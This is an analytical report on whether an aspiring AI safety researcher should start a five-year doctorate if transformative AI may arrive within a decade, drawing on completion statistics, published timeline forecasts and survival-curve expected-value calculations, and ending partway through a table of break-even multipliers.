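# The expected value of a five-year doctorate if transformative AI arrives within a decade

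## What is being decided, and what a doctorate involves

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or behaviour their developers did not intend. People often enter the field, as they do most research fields, through a doctorate, usually in computer science. Some forecasters expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, within a decade. If they are right, a student who enrols now may graduate after many of the important decisions about such systems have been made. If they are wrong, the student has a career of several decades in which to benefit from good training.

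Many American computer science departments close doctoral applications in December. Someone who applies in December 2026 starts around September 2027 and, if the doctorate takes five years, finishes around mid-2032. They could instead spend those five years working on AI safety without the degree.

A master's student in artificial intelligence at the University of Amsterdam described the dilemma in *How should my timelines influence my career choice?*, a question on an online forum. The student had planned to apply for doctoral positions relevant to safety and then become a research scientist. Recent progress in AI had since led the student to tentatively estimate about a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence within 15 years, and engineering seemed to need much less preparation than a doctorate of four to five years. The student thought the answer depended on personal fit, on how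 valuable an engineer and a researcher would each be in the years just before human-level AI, and on how an engineer one year from now compares with a researcher five or six years from now. The last comparison is difficult because the researcher's contribution might be larger but would start later, and nobody knows at what point it would come too late.

### Courses, research and thesis

The US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) surveys everyone who earns a research doctorate in the country. Its report *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities* defines a research doctorate as a degree that requires a dissertation or an equivalent project, prepares students to make original contributions to a field, and is not mainly intended to train them to practice a profession. In 2024, 98.5% of these degrees were PhDs.

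In the United States, a student can start a doctorate straight after a bachelor's degree. Courses fill much of the first year or two, and most departments require students to pass a qualifying examination before they go on. The student does research alongside the courses, and then full time, under an adviser, a professor who helps choose the problems and criticises the work. The thesis typically combines two or three substantial pieces of research, often already published as papers, and the student defends it before a committee. Many students start research in their first year, so the degree is more like a junior research job with classes than five more years of school.

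A British doctorate has far less coursework, and the student starts the thesis almost at once. *PhD research degrees* (2007), a study by HEFCE, which then funded English universities, described the normal timetable for students who began in 1996 with money from a Research Council, a public funder of science. Their funding lasted three years. They would submit the thesis early in the fourth academic year, take an oral examination about two months later, spend a month or so on corrections, and receive the degree between January and April. On that timetable, someone who starts in September 2027 would hold the degree in early 2031, more than a year before the American student plans to finish. Doctorates in continental Europe also mostly take three to four years, but many programmes there expect a master's degree at entry. An applicant with only a bachelor's degree would first need another year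 or two of study, which can cancel out the time saved.

Students in computing seldom pay for their doctorates themselves. Among people who earned American doctorates in computer science in 2024, 87.3% had received tuition remission, according to NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*. A stipend covers living costs, most often in return for work as a research assistant on a project funded by the adviser's grant; other students teach or win a fellowship. In Britain, the largest single funder of postgraduate research is UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that contains the research councils, according to its *Understanding the full economic costs of doctoral training* (2024). Universities in Germany and the Netherlands often employ doctoral students on fixed-term contracts. Students mainly give up time and the difference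 between a stipend and an ordinary salary.

Applicants cannot count on a place. In the Computing Research Association's annual survey of university computing departments, 125 departments reported 47,267 doctoral applications for 2025 and 141 reported 5,955 offers, or roughly one offer for every eight applications. Most people apply to several departments, so their chance of getting at least one offer should be better than that. Still, in December they decide only whether to apply. They choose between a doctorate and something else the following spring, when they know which offers they have.

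### How long it takes, and how many finish

The planned length of an American programme is five years, but the typical graduate takes longer. For computer science doctorates in 2024, NCSES gives a median of 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme, 6.8 years from the start of graduate school and 8.0 years from the bachelor's degree. The medians differ because many people do something else before the doctorate. Of these graduates, 70.3% held a master's degree, and a master's from another university usually counts towards the time in graduate school but not the time in the doctoral programme. The relevant median for someone about to enrol is 5.7 years, which would put a September 2027 starter's graduation at about mid-2033, a year after the date in the plan.

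CRA's *Time to Degree in Computing* (2014) reports that people who earned computing doctorates between 2004 and 2012 took a median of about 7.6 years from first entering graduate school. Fewer than 10% took less than five years. The slowest tenth took more than 14, though CRA thought it unlikely that anyone was a full-time student for all of that time. The corresponding median for computing as a whole was 7.0 years in 2024, so time to degree may have fallen slightly, but the comparison is rough because NCSES changed its classification of fields in 2021.

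These medians cover only people who graduated, and in computing many entrants have not. The best-known American figures come from the Council of Graduate Schools, an association of universities, which followed students who entered doctoral programmes between 1992 and 1998. Fifteen institutions sent data on 17 computing programmes, and CRA reports that 41.5% of entrants to those programmes had a doctorate ten years later. The average was 54.7% in mathematics and the physical sciences and 63.6% in engineering. By the tenth year 51.4% of the computing students had left, about half of them within the first two years, and the rest had neither left nor finished.

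Presentation slides from the Council of Graduate Schools (2008) give completion rates by year for all fields together. Only 23% of entrants had finished by the end of year five, 36% by the end of year six, 46% by the end of year seven and 57% by the end of year ten. A student who entered one of those programmes planning to finish in five years was therefore much more likely than not to miss that target.

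Figures about the students of the 1990s probably don't apply very well to someone who starts in 2027. The ten years after those students enrolled included the dot-com boom, and CRA suggests that computing students may have had more temptation and more opportunity to leave than students in other fields or at other times. But AI companies now recruit from the same departments, so the temptation remains. Someone who leaves for a well-paid job has not failed in any ordinary sense. The 41.5% figure is best read as a warning that completion is uncertain, and a department's own recent record would be a better guide to its students' odds.

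British completion rates look much higher. HEFCE found that 72% of students who began a full-time doctorate in 1996–97 had finished within seven years, and 76% within ten. Many took longer than the standard timetable, however, and only 36% of the Research Council students who finished did so within four years. UKCGE's *Postgraduate research degree qualification rates improving* summarises a later projection that around 73% of students who began in England in 2010–11 would qualify within seven years, and around 80% eventually. That projection covered only students from the UK and the EU, according to Times Higher Education's *PhD completion rates, 2013* (2013).

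The British and American percentages cover different groups of students, so the difference between them does not measure the advantage of studying in Britain. The British figures include every subject, and in the American data the ten-year completion rate for computing was 41.5%, well below the 57% for all fields together. HEFCE also left out students who were no longer active on a research degree after their first year, whereas the American figures count the many students who left early. Some of the gap may still be real, since a student who starts on the thesis in the first month has fewer stages at which to stop.

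### What the person would do instead

The value of a doctorate depends on the best thing the applicant would otherwise do, which this report calls the direct path. For some applicants, it is a research or engineering job at an AI company, a non-profit organisation or a government institute. For others, it is a fellowship of a few months, in which an experienced researcher guides a newcomer through a project, followed by whatever job the fellowship leads to. Some people work independently, on a grant or savings.

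The direct path includes what the person would learn on the job. A new engineer spends the first year or two getting up to speed, and after five years knows a great deal that they did not learn at university. Someone who finishes a doctorate in 2032 should therefore be compared with the same person after five years of work, not with the untrained applicant of 2027. The direct path also may not lead to the same job five years sooner. Some research posts require a doctorate or nearly require one, so a person who skips the degree may end up in a different kind of work.

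Choosing a doctorate does not commit someone to a university career. In 2025, 61.4% of new American PhDs in computing whose employment was known went to industry, according to CRA. Many graduates therefore join the kind of company they could have tried to join at the start, and the question is what the doctorate enables them to do there that they could not have done without it.

### Timelines, deadlines and expected value

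People who discuss this choice usually begin with their timelines. A timeline here is a probability distribution over the date of an AI milestone. It gives some chance to 2028, some to 2029 and so on, including distant dates and perhaps never. Someone whose median is 2035 thinks the milestone is as likely as not to come after that, possibly much later. The milestone also varies. It is hard to say when AI would have changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so forecasters tend to ask about narrower stand-ins, such as the human-level machine intelligence in the Amsterdam student's question.

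The date that matters for a career is the person's deadline, after which their research can no longer affect important decisions. It may fall before transformative AI arrives, if developers settle the design of the decisive systems a year or two ahead, or afterwards, if people still have important choices to make while the technology spreads. Two researchers who expect transformative AI at the same time can have different deadlines, because some kinds of work take longer to reach the people who would use them.

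Nobody knows when the deadline will fall, so the two options have to be compared across several possible deadlines, usually by expected value. The expected value of an option is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the deadline will fall in either September 2031 or September 2045. Let one unit be the useful research that the person would do in a year on the direct path. Someone who starts on that path in September 2027 produces 4 units before the early deadline or 18 before the late one. Suppose also that a doctoral student produces half as much per year, and that a graduate, after five years of study, produces one and a half times as much. The doctorate then yields 2 units by the early deadline. By the late one, it yields 2.5 units from the student years and 19.5 from the thirteen years after them, for a total of 22.

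If the early deadline has a probability of 40%, the expected values are:

- doctorate: 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 22 = 14.0 units
- direct path: 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 18 = 12.4 units

On these numbers the doctorate comes out ahead, even though it has a 40% chance of being the worse choice. Its 14.0 units are an average, used to rank the options before the outcome is known; the actual result will be either 2 or 22. If the probability of the early deadline were above two-thirds and nothing else changed, the direct path would come out ahead. The calculation counts only useful research, so whether the person would be miserable in a doctorate, or could live on the stipend, has to be considered separately, except where misery or money worries would make the research worse.

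### Where people disagree

Advisers and prospective students are divided over whether starting a five-year doctorate now makes sense. Some hold that forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive should hardly affect the decision, because they are so uncertain and because a student's fit with a particular programme and supervisor matters more. Others think a long degree now makes no sense for anyone who aims to influence how transformative AI turns out. Still others say the field is short of researchers who can choose the right question and direct others in answering it, and that doctorates train such people. They disagree partly about dates and partly about how five years of doctoral training affect a person's research, so two people who agree on the dates can still give the same student opposite advice.

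## Choose the date that counts and put probabilities on it

Applicants have to decide which event would set their deadline before they can put probabilities on it. Published forecasts cover many different events, most of them only loosely connected to how long one person's research will matter.

### Which event to forecast

Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Others concern the automation of AI research. Forecasters watch that milestone closely because a system that can do AI research could help build a better system, which could then build an even better one. They call this loop recursive self-improvement, and some expect it to produce years' worth of progress in months.

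Both milestones are about what AI can do, whereas an applicant wants to know how long human research can still change the outcome. Zvi's November 2026 blog post *Quickly, There's No Time* separates several things people may mean when they ask how much time is left. These include the time until a system has some particular ability, until AI changes the physical world, and until humans no longer play a real part in AI research. Another is the time until a point of no return, after which human decisions can't in practice change how things turn out. The point of no return comes closest to what this report means by a deadline, but it applies to everyone at once, and one person's research may stop mattering sooner.

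The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar choice in *Broad Timelines* (2026), where he asks when AI will cause dramatic changes to civilisation. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the world's rate of technological progress. A reader objected that these three could happen at very different times, and that people might argue for years about whether any of them had happened. Ord agreed that they were vague, but replied that he wanted to know how long his work had to take effect, and that a more precise question would leave him with a second forecast to make. If he predicted when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, he would still have to work out how that date relates to the deadline for making AI safe. He might also spend a lot of effort on the last 1% of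 jobs, which could stay human for legal reasons unrelated to the danger.

Ord seems right about what matters for a career, but nobody can check a date for a vague event against other people's forecasts. A workable compromise is to start from a forecast for a well-defined event, then write down how much earlier or later than that date the deadline should fall.

*Timelines to what?* (2026), a post in the newsletter Multiplier, replaces the single event with a distribution that spreads the importance of decisions about AI over time. Some of the most important decisions have probably already been made. Others will come shortly before or after the first systems that could threaten human survival. If humanity gets past that danger, people will still have to decide what to use AI's abilities for. The author then adjusts each period for leverage, meaning how much one unit of work changes the outcome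 if a particular timeline turns out to be true, and calls the result the DIAL distribution (Decision Importance, Adjusted for Leverage).

The post's example is a two-year master's degree in public policy, from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree makes the graduate 40% more effective until the end of 2036 and has no effect after that. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, someone who skips the degree gets seven years of work at the ordinary rate, and the graduate gets five years at 1.4 times that rate, so the two options tie. In the post's calculation with a range of possible dates, the degree comes out slightly ahead.

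The author bases the importance of decisions in each period on a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who endorsed something like 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. A simple way to use these shares is to multiply each one by the person's effectiveness in that period. The direct path then scores 100. The student scores 0 for the period before 2029, 1.4 × 45 = 63 for the next two periods and 40 for the last, for a total of 103.

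The leverage adjustment reverses this result. The author triples the weight of the period before 2029, cuts the weight of the period after 2036 to a third, and rescales the total to 100%. The shares become about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, and the student's score falls to about 73. The author adapted the weights from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and admits that they may be completely wrong. Because the weights determine the result in this example, it makes sense to keep leverage separate from importance until the dates are settled.

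The example also treats work as useful only for decisions made in the same period. That suits a policy adviser, who has to be in the job when a minister decides. Research usually stays useful for longer, since a method published in 2028 can still help someone design a system in 2034. Each year of a researcher's work should therefore count towards all the important decisions still ahead. A survival curve, S(t), does this by giving the probability that the deadline has not passed t years after the degree would begin.

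### Todd's three scenarios

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gave similar advice in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He defines a timeline as the time until the years in which a person can have the most impact. For someone focused on AI, he thinks those are probably the years just before and after AGI. If AI spreads slowly, there could still be plenty to do 10 or 15 years after AGI. He therefore thinks everyone should plan for at least the next five or ten years, even if they expect AGI sooner.

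Todd plans around three scenarios. In the fastest, companies automate AI research within one to four years, and AI then makes perhaps five years of progress in three months to a year. Very capable general AI could exist around 2028, before companies have automated most jobs or built many useful robots. Someone who started in September 2027 would still be near the beginning of their doctorate.

In the middle scenario, AI systems that can do AI research arrive in the early 2030s, or they arrive earlier but better software alone doesn't speed up progress much. Companies then have to build far more chips, so the acceleration takes three to ten years, and very powerful systems appear by the end of the 2030s. The same student would graduate around when that acceleration begins and could have several important years left.

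The slowest scenario is a plateau. Todd thinks computing power could keep growing at roughly its present pace until 2028 and more slowly until about 2032. If companies still haven't automated AI research by then, progress might stall until somebody finds a new approach or the economy grows enough to pay for more computing. In that case, the student would have most of a career to use the training. Todd considers a plateau increasingly unlikely and wouldn't make it his main bet.

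Todd doesn't put probabilities on the three scenarios, so we can't calculate an expected value from them alone. They are useful for checking that a plan doesn't depend on just one scenario. Qureshi, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in the same month, adds that people needn't all prepare for the same scenario, because a new graduate and a senior government official are in very different positions to influence events.

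### Why the deadline may come before or after arrival

Developers choose how to train, test and secure an AI system before it exists, and some of these choices are hard to reverse. If they then use that system to design its successors, the successors may inherit its faults. A safety method that is ready six months later may be too late, even if life outside the AI companies has hardly changed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) warn that companies are not on track to give automated researchers the right goals, and that recursive self-improvement with badly aligned systems would put humanity in an extremely bad position.

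Research also takes time to reach the people who could use it. Researchers have to finish the experiments and write them up, others have to check the result, and an engineer has to make the method work on a much larger system. The developer may then wait for the next training run. If all this takes a year, the work has to be finished a year before the decision it is meant to influence. An employee of the developer might hand a result to a colleague within days, while it could be several years before anyone uses a theoretical idea from a university.

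A researcher's deadline could also come early if AI systems become able to do research better and more cheaply than people. One more human researcher may then add very little, even though governments and companies still face important choices. Someone who designs experiments might therefore have an earlier deadline than someone who advises a government. An applicant should ask whether their kind of work would still help once research is automated.

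If the technology spreads slowly, the deadline can fall well after arrival. For example, Multiplier gives Greenblatt's forecast for the full automation of AI research as a 25% chance by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031, but he places 60% of the importance of decisions after 2032. Using his automation date as the deadline would leave out most of what he thinks is at stake.

How much that later period should count depends on how much humans can still contribute during it. An applicant who expects AI systems to take control soon after they automate research should use a date close to automation, while one who expects years of human-led deployment should use a later date. An applicant who can't decide can give some weight to each.

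### The newest forecasts

The AI Futures Project published its latest forecast on 10 November 2026. All the authors now expect what they call a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. They define its arrival as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

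These dates are much earlier than the group's previous ones. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish forecaster, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median was around 2030. They changed their minds mainly because METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimated in a report that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically.

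The authors' estimates vary by more than a year across several methods. Their main model gives a median of February 2027 when fitted to their reading of METR's estimate. Extrapolating from developers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The authors published quickly and say the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusion. Even the most aggressive version of the model they used in August had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration this large by November. Forecasters should revise their views after such a surprise, but a model that has just been badly wrong is a weak basis for a precise new date.

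Outsiders can't fully check the report behind the change. METR estimated a speed-up of about two, with a range of about 1.3 to 3. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published version. That analysis would help to show whether the acceleration can continue. Zvi thinks the AI Futures Project has gone a little too far, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slowed development.

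People at AI companies were already giving early dates. Qureshi reports that in spring 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance to automated AI research by the end of 2028. In October, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said that AGI could arrive in two to three years. He had said five to ten years in December 2025 and around 2030 in May 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, so his public statements may not be pure forecasts.

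Experts outside the companies expect a longer wait. From 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute ran its latest timelines survey of specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 2050 as the experts' median year for AGI. That figure assumes that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The institute asked separately how likely this was, and the median would be later if it included the possibility that it doesn't happen this century.

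On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the average forecast for the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over a five-year period, according to a graph that the research organisation Forethought printed with Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*. The date depends on the question. In late July 2026, Metaculus listed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Both forecasts predate METR's report.

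AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2023. Wesney (2026) reports in *Futures of Intelligence* that the respondents' median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. Their median date for the automation of every occupation was 2116. The survey is now three years old, so its dates are a poor guide to what the same researchers would answer today, but the 69-year gap between the two answers is still instructive.

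### Whom to believe

Past accuracy gives some reason to favour the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. The leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Someone who had expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take 6 to 18 months to come true would have done fairly well.

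That record covers a short period and mostly concerns what AI systems could do next, so it doesn't settle how quickly they will manage whole research projects without help. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI to argue that real work there is messier than the tasks in most tests, and that the real tasks AI systems can handle are much shorter. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the fast forecasts had implied.

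Naam's evidence and METR's report can both be right, because AI might speed up researchers a great deal while people still have to handle the longest and least defined tasks. METR was studying Anthropic, though, and Naam had little comparable data from the company. An applicant has good reason to give both sides some weight.

### How much of the disagreement comes from definitions

Differences in wording explain some of the spread. The two AI Impacts questions produced different dates within the same survey, and the two Metaculus questions did so on the same website. The investor Nathan Benaich ended his *State of AI Report 2026*, published on 8 October, with the prediction "AGI 2027" and didn't define AGI at all. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) asks how anyone will be able to judge a year later whether the prediction came true. A forecast that vague can't be used in a calculation.

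Wesney goes further and attributes almost all of the variation in public AGI forecasts to people mixing up different levels of ability. That can't explain the largest gap above. According to Lee, the Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The AI Futures Project's second milestone is AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, which sounds harder. Yet its forecasters give it a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the institute's panel gives a median of 2050 for the apparently easier milestone. The panel answered about six months earlier, and more than half of its members would have to agree that AGI had arrived, which could add some delay. Those differences hardly account for two decades, so the two groups must also disagree about how fast AI will improve.

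Forecasters with different timelines may still expect the same test results next year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that their timelines can differ because one of them thinks the tests are weaker evidence about real work, and gives Lifland and the company Mechanize as an example. More good test results would therefore not bring everyone's timelines together.

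In an August 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord listed 14 common mistakes. One is using the same words for very different things, and another is forecasting what *could* happen as though it *will*. A company might be able to automate some work but take years to do it because of its customers, the law or the cost. An applicant may need the date when AI could do the work if the danger lies inside the developer's own laboratory, and the date when it will do the work if the danger comes from wide use.

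### Conditions, and what a pause would change

Many forecasts also assume something about what people will choose to do. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) assumed no large catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or companies, and no serious disruption to supply chains. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, assumed that development would go as fast as is technically feasible. The November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. An applicant who copies these dates without the conditions will put the deadline too early, by an amount that depends on how likely a slowdown is and how long it would last.

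A slowdown is at least possible. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. In *AI #197*, a newsletter from early December 2026, Zvi describes a second essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on pacing the development of the most advanced systems. Amodei sets out what he thinks legislation should include. Zvi also describes a measurement suggested by OpenAI that could help with pacing. He names GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model, so companies are still releasing more advanced systems while they discuss how to slow down.

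If one laboratory stops training for a few weeks, the deadline moves by a few weeks at most, and perhaps not at all if its competitors carry on. That makes almost no difference to a five-year degree. For a student to graduate safely before the deadline, a pause would probably have to last for years and include every leading developer. It would also have to begin before the important choices had been made. Safety research might be especially valuable during such a pause, because its results could affect whether and how the companies started again, but a student would spend at least part of that time in training.

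### From quantiles to a survival curve

Forecasters usually publish a few points from their distribution. They might give the date by which they see a 25% chance of an event and the date by which they see a 50% chance. These dates are quantiles. An applicant can turn them into a survival curve as follows:

1. Write down the event and any conditions attached to the forecast.
2. List the probability that the event has happened by each date given.
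3. Subtract each probability from 1.
4. Count t from the start of the degree, here September 2027.
5. Join the points with straight lines, which assumes that the risk is spread evenly between one date and the next.
6. Move the curve if the deadline differs from the forecast event, and add an assumption about the years after the last date.

Greenblatt's importance shares make a good example because they already refer to decisions. They describe how importance is spread over time, not when a single unknown deadline will fall, but the arithmetic is the same. If 40% of the importance lies before 2033, research finished at the start of that year can affect the remaining 60%, so S is 0.60. The shares give an S of 0.85 at the start of 2029 and 0.40 at the start of 2037.

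If the first 15% of the probability is spread evenly over 2027 and 2028, one-third of it, or 5%, falls before the degree begins in September 2027, so S(0) is 0.95. A curve drawn up in December 2026 can start below 1 because the deadline could pass between the application and the first day of classes.

Five years later, in September 2032, 3.67 of the four years from 2029 to 2032 have passed. Those four years hold 25% of the importance, so:

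S(5) = 0.85 − 0.25 × (3.67 / 4) = 0.62

A student who takes the typical 5.7 years graduates around May 2033, when S is 0.58. On these estimates, a student who finishes on time can still influence a little over three-fifths of what matters, and one who takes the typical time can influence slightly less.

Ord summarised Kokotajlo's earlier forecast for transformative AI as a 28% chance during the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Those terms end within weeks of the dates Greenblatt used. The last column below shows this forecast for comparison, with the first 28% spread over 2027 and 2028.

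| Date | t | S from Greenblatt's decision shares | S from Kokotajlo's earlier arrival forecast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| September 2027, start | 0 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| January 2029 | 1.3 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| September 2032, planned graduation | 5 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| May 2033, typical graduation | 5.7 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| January 2037 | 9.3 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The columns differ because the two men have different views and because the events are different. If Kokotajlo also thinks important decisions will follow the arrival of transformative AI, his curve for a deadline should be higher than the one in the table.

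An applicant can allow for slow adoption by reading the curve at a later year. If research takes a year to reach the people who need it, the relevant value at graduation is S(6), which is about 0.57 on Greenblatt's shares, compared with 0.62 for research that people can use at once. A delay lowers the value more where the curve is steep.

Both sets of numbers in the table are older than the METR report, so the November forecast needs a separate curve. If the deadline is the date when AI becomes better than top experts at virtually all tasks, the 35–65% range puts S between 0.35 and 0.65 at the start of 2028, four months after the degree begins. Lifland and colleagues don't give enough later dates to continue the curve, so the applicant has to add an assumption. If S halves between then and September 2032, S(5) is between about 0.18 and 0.33.

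This curve still assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Let q be the probability of a long slowdown. The overall value at each date is:

S(t) = q × S(t) with a slowdown + (1 − q) × S(t) without one

Without a slowdown, S(5) might be 0.25, a value from the middle of the range above. If a slowdown would restore Greenblatt's 0.62 and q is 25%, the overall S(5) is 0.25 × 0.62 + 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.34. The chance of a slowdown helps the student, but S(5) is still closer to 0.25 than to 0.62.

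Greenblatt leaves 40% of the importance after 2036, the last quantile, without dividing it among later years. If it continued to run out at 5 percentage points a year, as in 2033–2036, none would remain after 2044. It could just as well stretch over several more decades, which would favour anyone who invests in training now. How that 40% is spread doesn't change S at graduation, but it affects how much a graduate can expect to do afterwards.

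### A median is not an appointment

On Kokotajlo's earlier curve, the median falls around the middle of 2031, but there is a 40% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by September 2032, when a student might finish. Treating the median as a fixed deadline would ignore that chance and imply that the student was certain to be too late and that everything the doctorate taught them would be wasted.

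Using Greenblatt's median, the start of 2035, leads to the opposite mistake. If that date were fixed, the graduate would have about two years and four months of useful work. If the shares are treated as probabilities for a single deadline, there is a 38% chance that the deadline passes before graduation and a 40% chance that the graduate has more than four years of useful work. The applicant needs both probabilities, which the median alone doesn't provide.

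Forecasters' medians also change while people are making plans. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been 2027 since 2022. By April 2025 he had moved it to 2028, by August to the end of 2029 and by November to 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), his median for automated coding moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by November 2026 he expected superhuman AI researchers in 2027. These dates are for different milestones, so they don't form a single series, but a student who planned around his latest date each time would have changed plans repeatedly within two years.

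Kokotajlo's full distribution has been much wider than those dates suggest. A reader of Ord's essay noted that Kokotajlo's 80% range for superintelligence then ran from 2027 to 2195. *Monday AI Radar 18* reports that Ord's own 80% range for AGI runs from 3 to 100 years. Ord used his distribution to decide whether to write a book. He thought there was a one-in-five chance that it would come out too late to matter, which reduced its expected value by a fifth but still left good reason to write it.

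## Calculate how much output the deadline removes

Ord could discount his book by the chance that it would be too late, because a book comes out on a single date. A researcher produces work every year, and each year's work has its own chance of being in time, so an applicant comparing a doctorate with the direct path has to apply the survival curve to every year of both.

### From a survival curve to two numbers

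As before, one unit is the useful research that the person would do in a year on the direct path. If there is an 80% chance that the deadline has not passed during the fourth year, that year is worth 0.8 units on average, because research only counts if it is done in time. Adding up all the years gives the expected value of the direct path. This total is the area under the survival curve S(t), since each year is a strip one year wide and S(t) high.

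Graduation divides the area into two parts: E, the area during the five years of the degree, and L, the area after them. E is the average number of degree years before the deadline, and L is the average number of useful years after graduation, counting zero whenever the deadline comes before graduation. Medical statisticians use the same area to measure how long patients survive within a fixed period, which *Augmenting the logrank test in the design of clinical trials* describes as a life expectancy over that period.

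The direct path yields one unit a year throughout. For the doctorate, two more numbers are needed. The student output rate, p, is the useful research a student does per year, as a fraction of what the direct path would yield in the same years. The graduate multiplier, m, is the same ratio for the years after graduation. The two options are then worth:

- direct path: E + L
- doctorate: pE + mL

We can check the formulas against the earlier example with two possible deadlines, which had a 40% chance of four useful years and a 60% chance of eighteen. E is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.6 years, and L is 0.6 × 13 = 7.8 years. With p at 0.5 and m at 1.5, the two formulas give 12.4 and 14.0 units, as before.

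Adding up units like this suits research better than some other careers. In a note to 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful*, Todd writes that what matters most in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is the total amount done before AGI. Communicators and movement builders have more reason to start early than this calculation suggests, because their returns compound as the people they reach go on to reach others.

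### The break-even multiplier

An applicant can estimate E and L from a survival curve but may have little idea what m would be. It helps to work out how large m would have to be for the doctorate to tie with the direct path. Setting the two values equal gives:

pE + mL = E + L

mL = L + (1 − p)E

m = 1 + (1 − p)E / L

This value of m is the break-even multiplier. The student gives up a share (1 − p) of each year's research during the degree, so (1 − p)E is the total useful research they can expect to lose. Dividing that by L, the number of useful years the graduate can expect to have, gives how much more they must produce in each of those years than they would have on the direct path.

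In the two-date example, the student gives up 2.3 units and has an expected 7.8 years to recover them. The graduate therefore has to produce about 0.29 units a year more than on the direct path, which makes the break-even multiplier 1.29. The example used a multiplier of 1.5, so the doctorate led to higher expected output.

The break-even multiplier depends only on the ratio of E to L, so a risk that reduces both by the same proportion doesn't change it. For example, if there is a 30% chance that the deadline passes before the first day of classes, E and L both fall by 30%. Both choices lose value, but the applicant has no new reason to prefer one to the other.

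### Four simple deadlines

Suppose first that the deadline will certainly fall in September 2037, ten years after the degree begins. The student has five useful years during the degree and five after it. If p is 0.5, the student gives up 2.5 units during the degree and has five years to make them up, so the break-even multiplier is 1.5.

If the deadline is certain to fall at year seven, the graduate has only two years to recover the same 2.5 units, and the required multiplier rises to 2.25. If the deadline falls before year five, L is zero and no multiplier is large enough, because the student has no time to use the training after graduating. The doctorate then matches the direct path only if p is 1, and beats it only if p is higher. A p of 1 or more is possible if the alternative is a job that leaves little time for safety research.

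Now suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the ten years after September 2027. It has a 50% chance of falling during the degree, after 2.5 years on average. Otherwise, all five degree years are useful, so E is 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.75. A graduate who finishes before the deadline has 2.5 useful years left on average, so L is 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25. The break-even multiplier is 1 + 0.5 × 3.75 / 1.25 = 2.5.

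Finally, suppose that the risk is the same every year and that the median deadline is ten years away. If the deadline hasn't passed by the start of a given year, there is a 6.7% chance that it falls within that year. The survival curve halves every ten years. E is about 4.23 and L about 10.20, which gives a break-even multiplier of about 1.21 if the career can go on indefinitely. Stopping the count 40 years after the start raises the multiplier only to 1.23.

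The table repeats the calculation for a student who produces nothing useful (p = 0) and for one who produces nearly as much as on the direct path (p = 0.8).

| Deadline | E | L | Break-even m if p = 0 | if p = 0.5 | if p = 0.8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Certain, year 10 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
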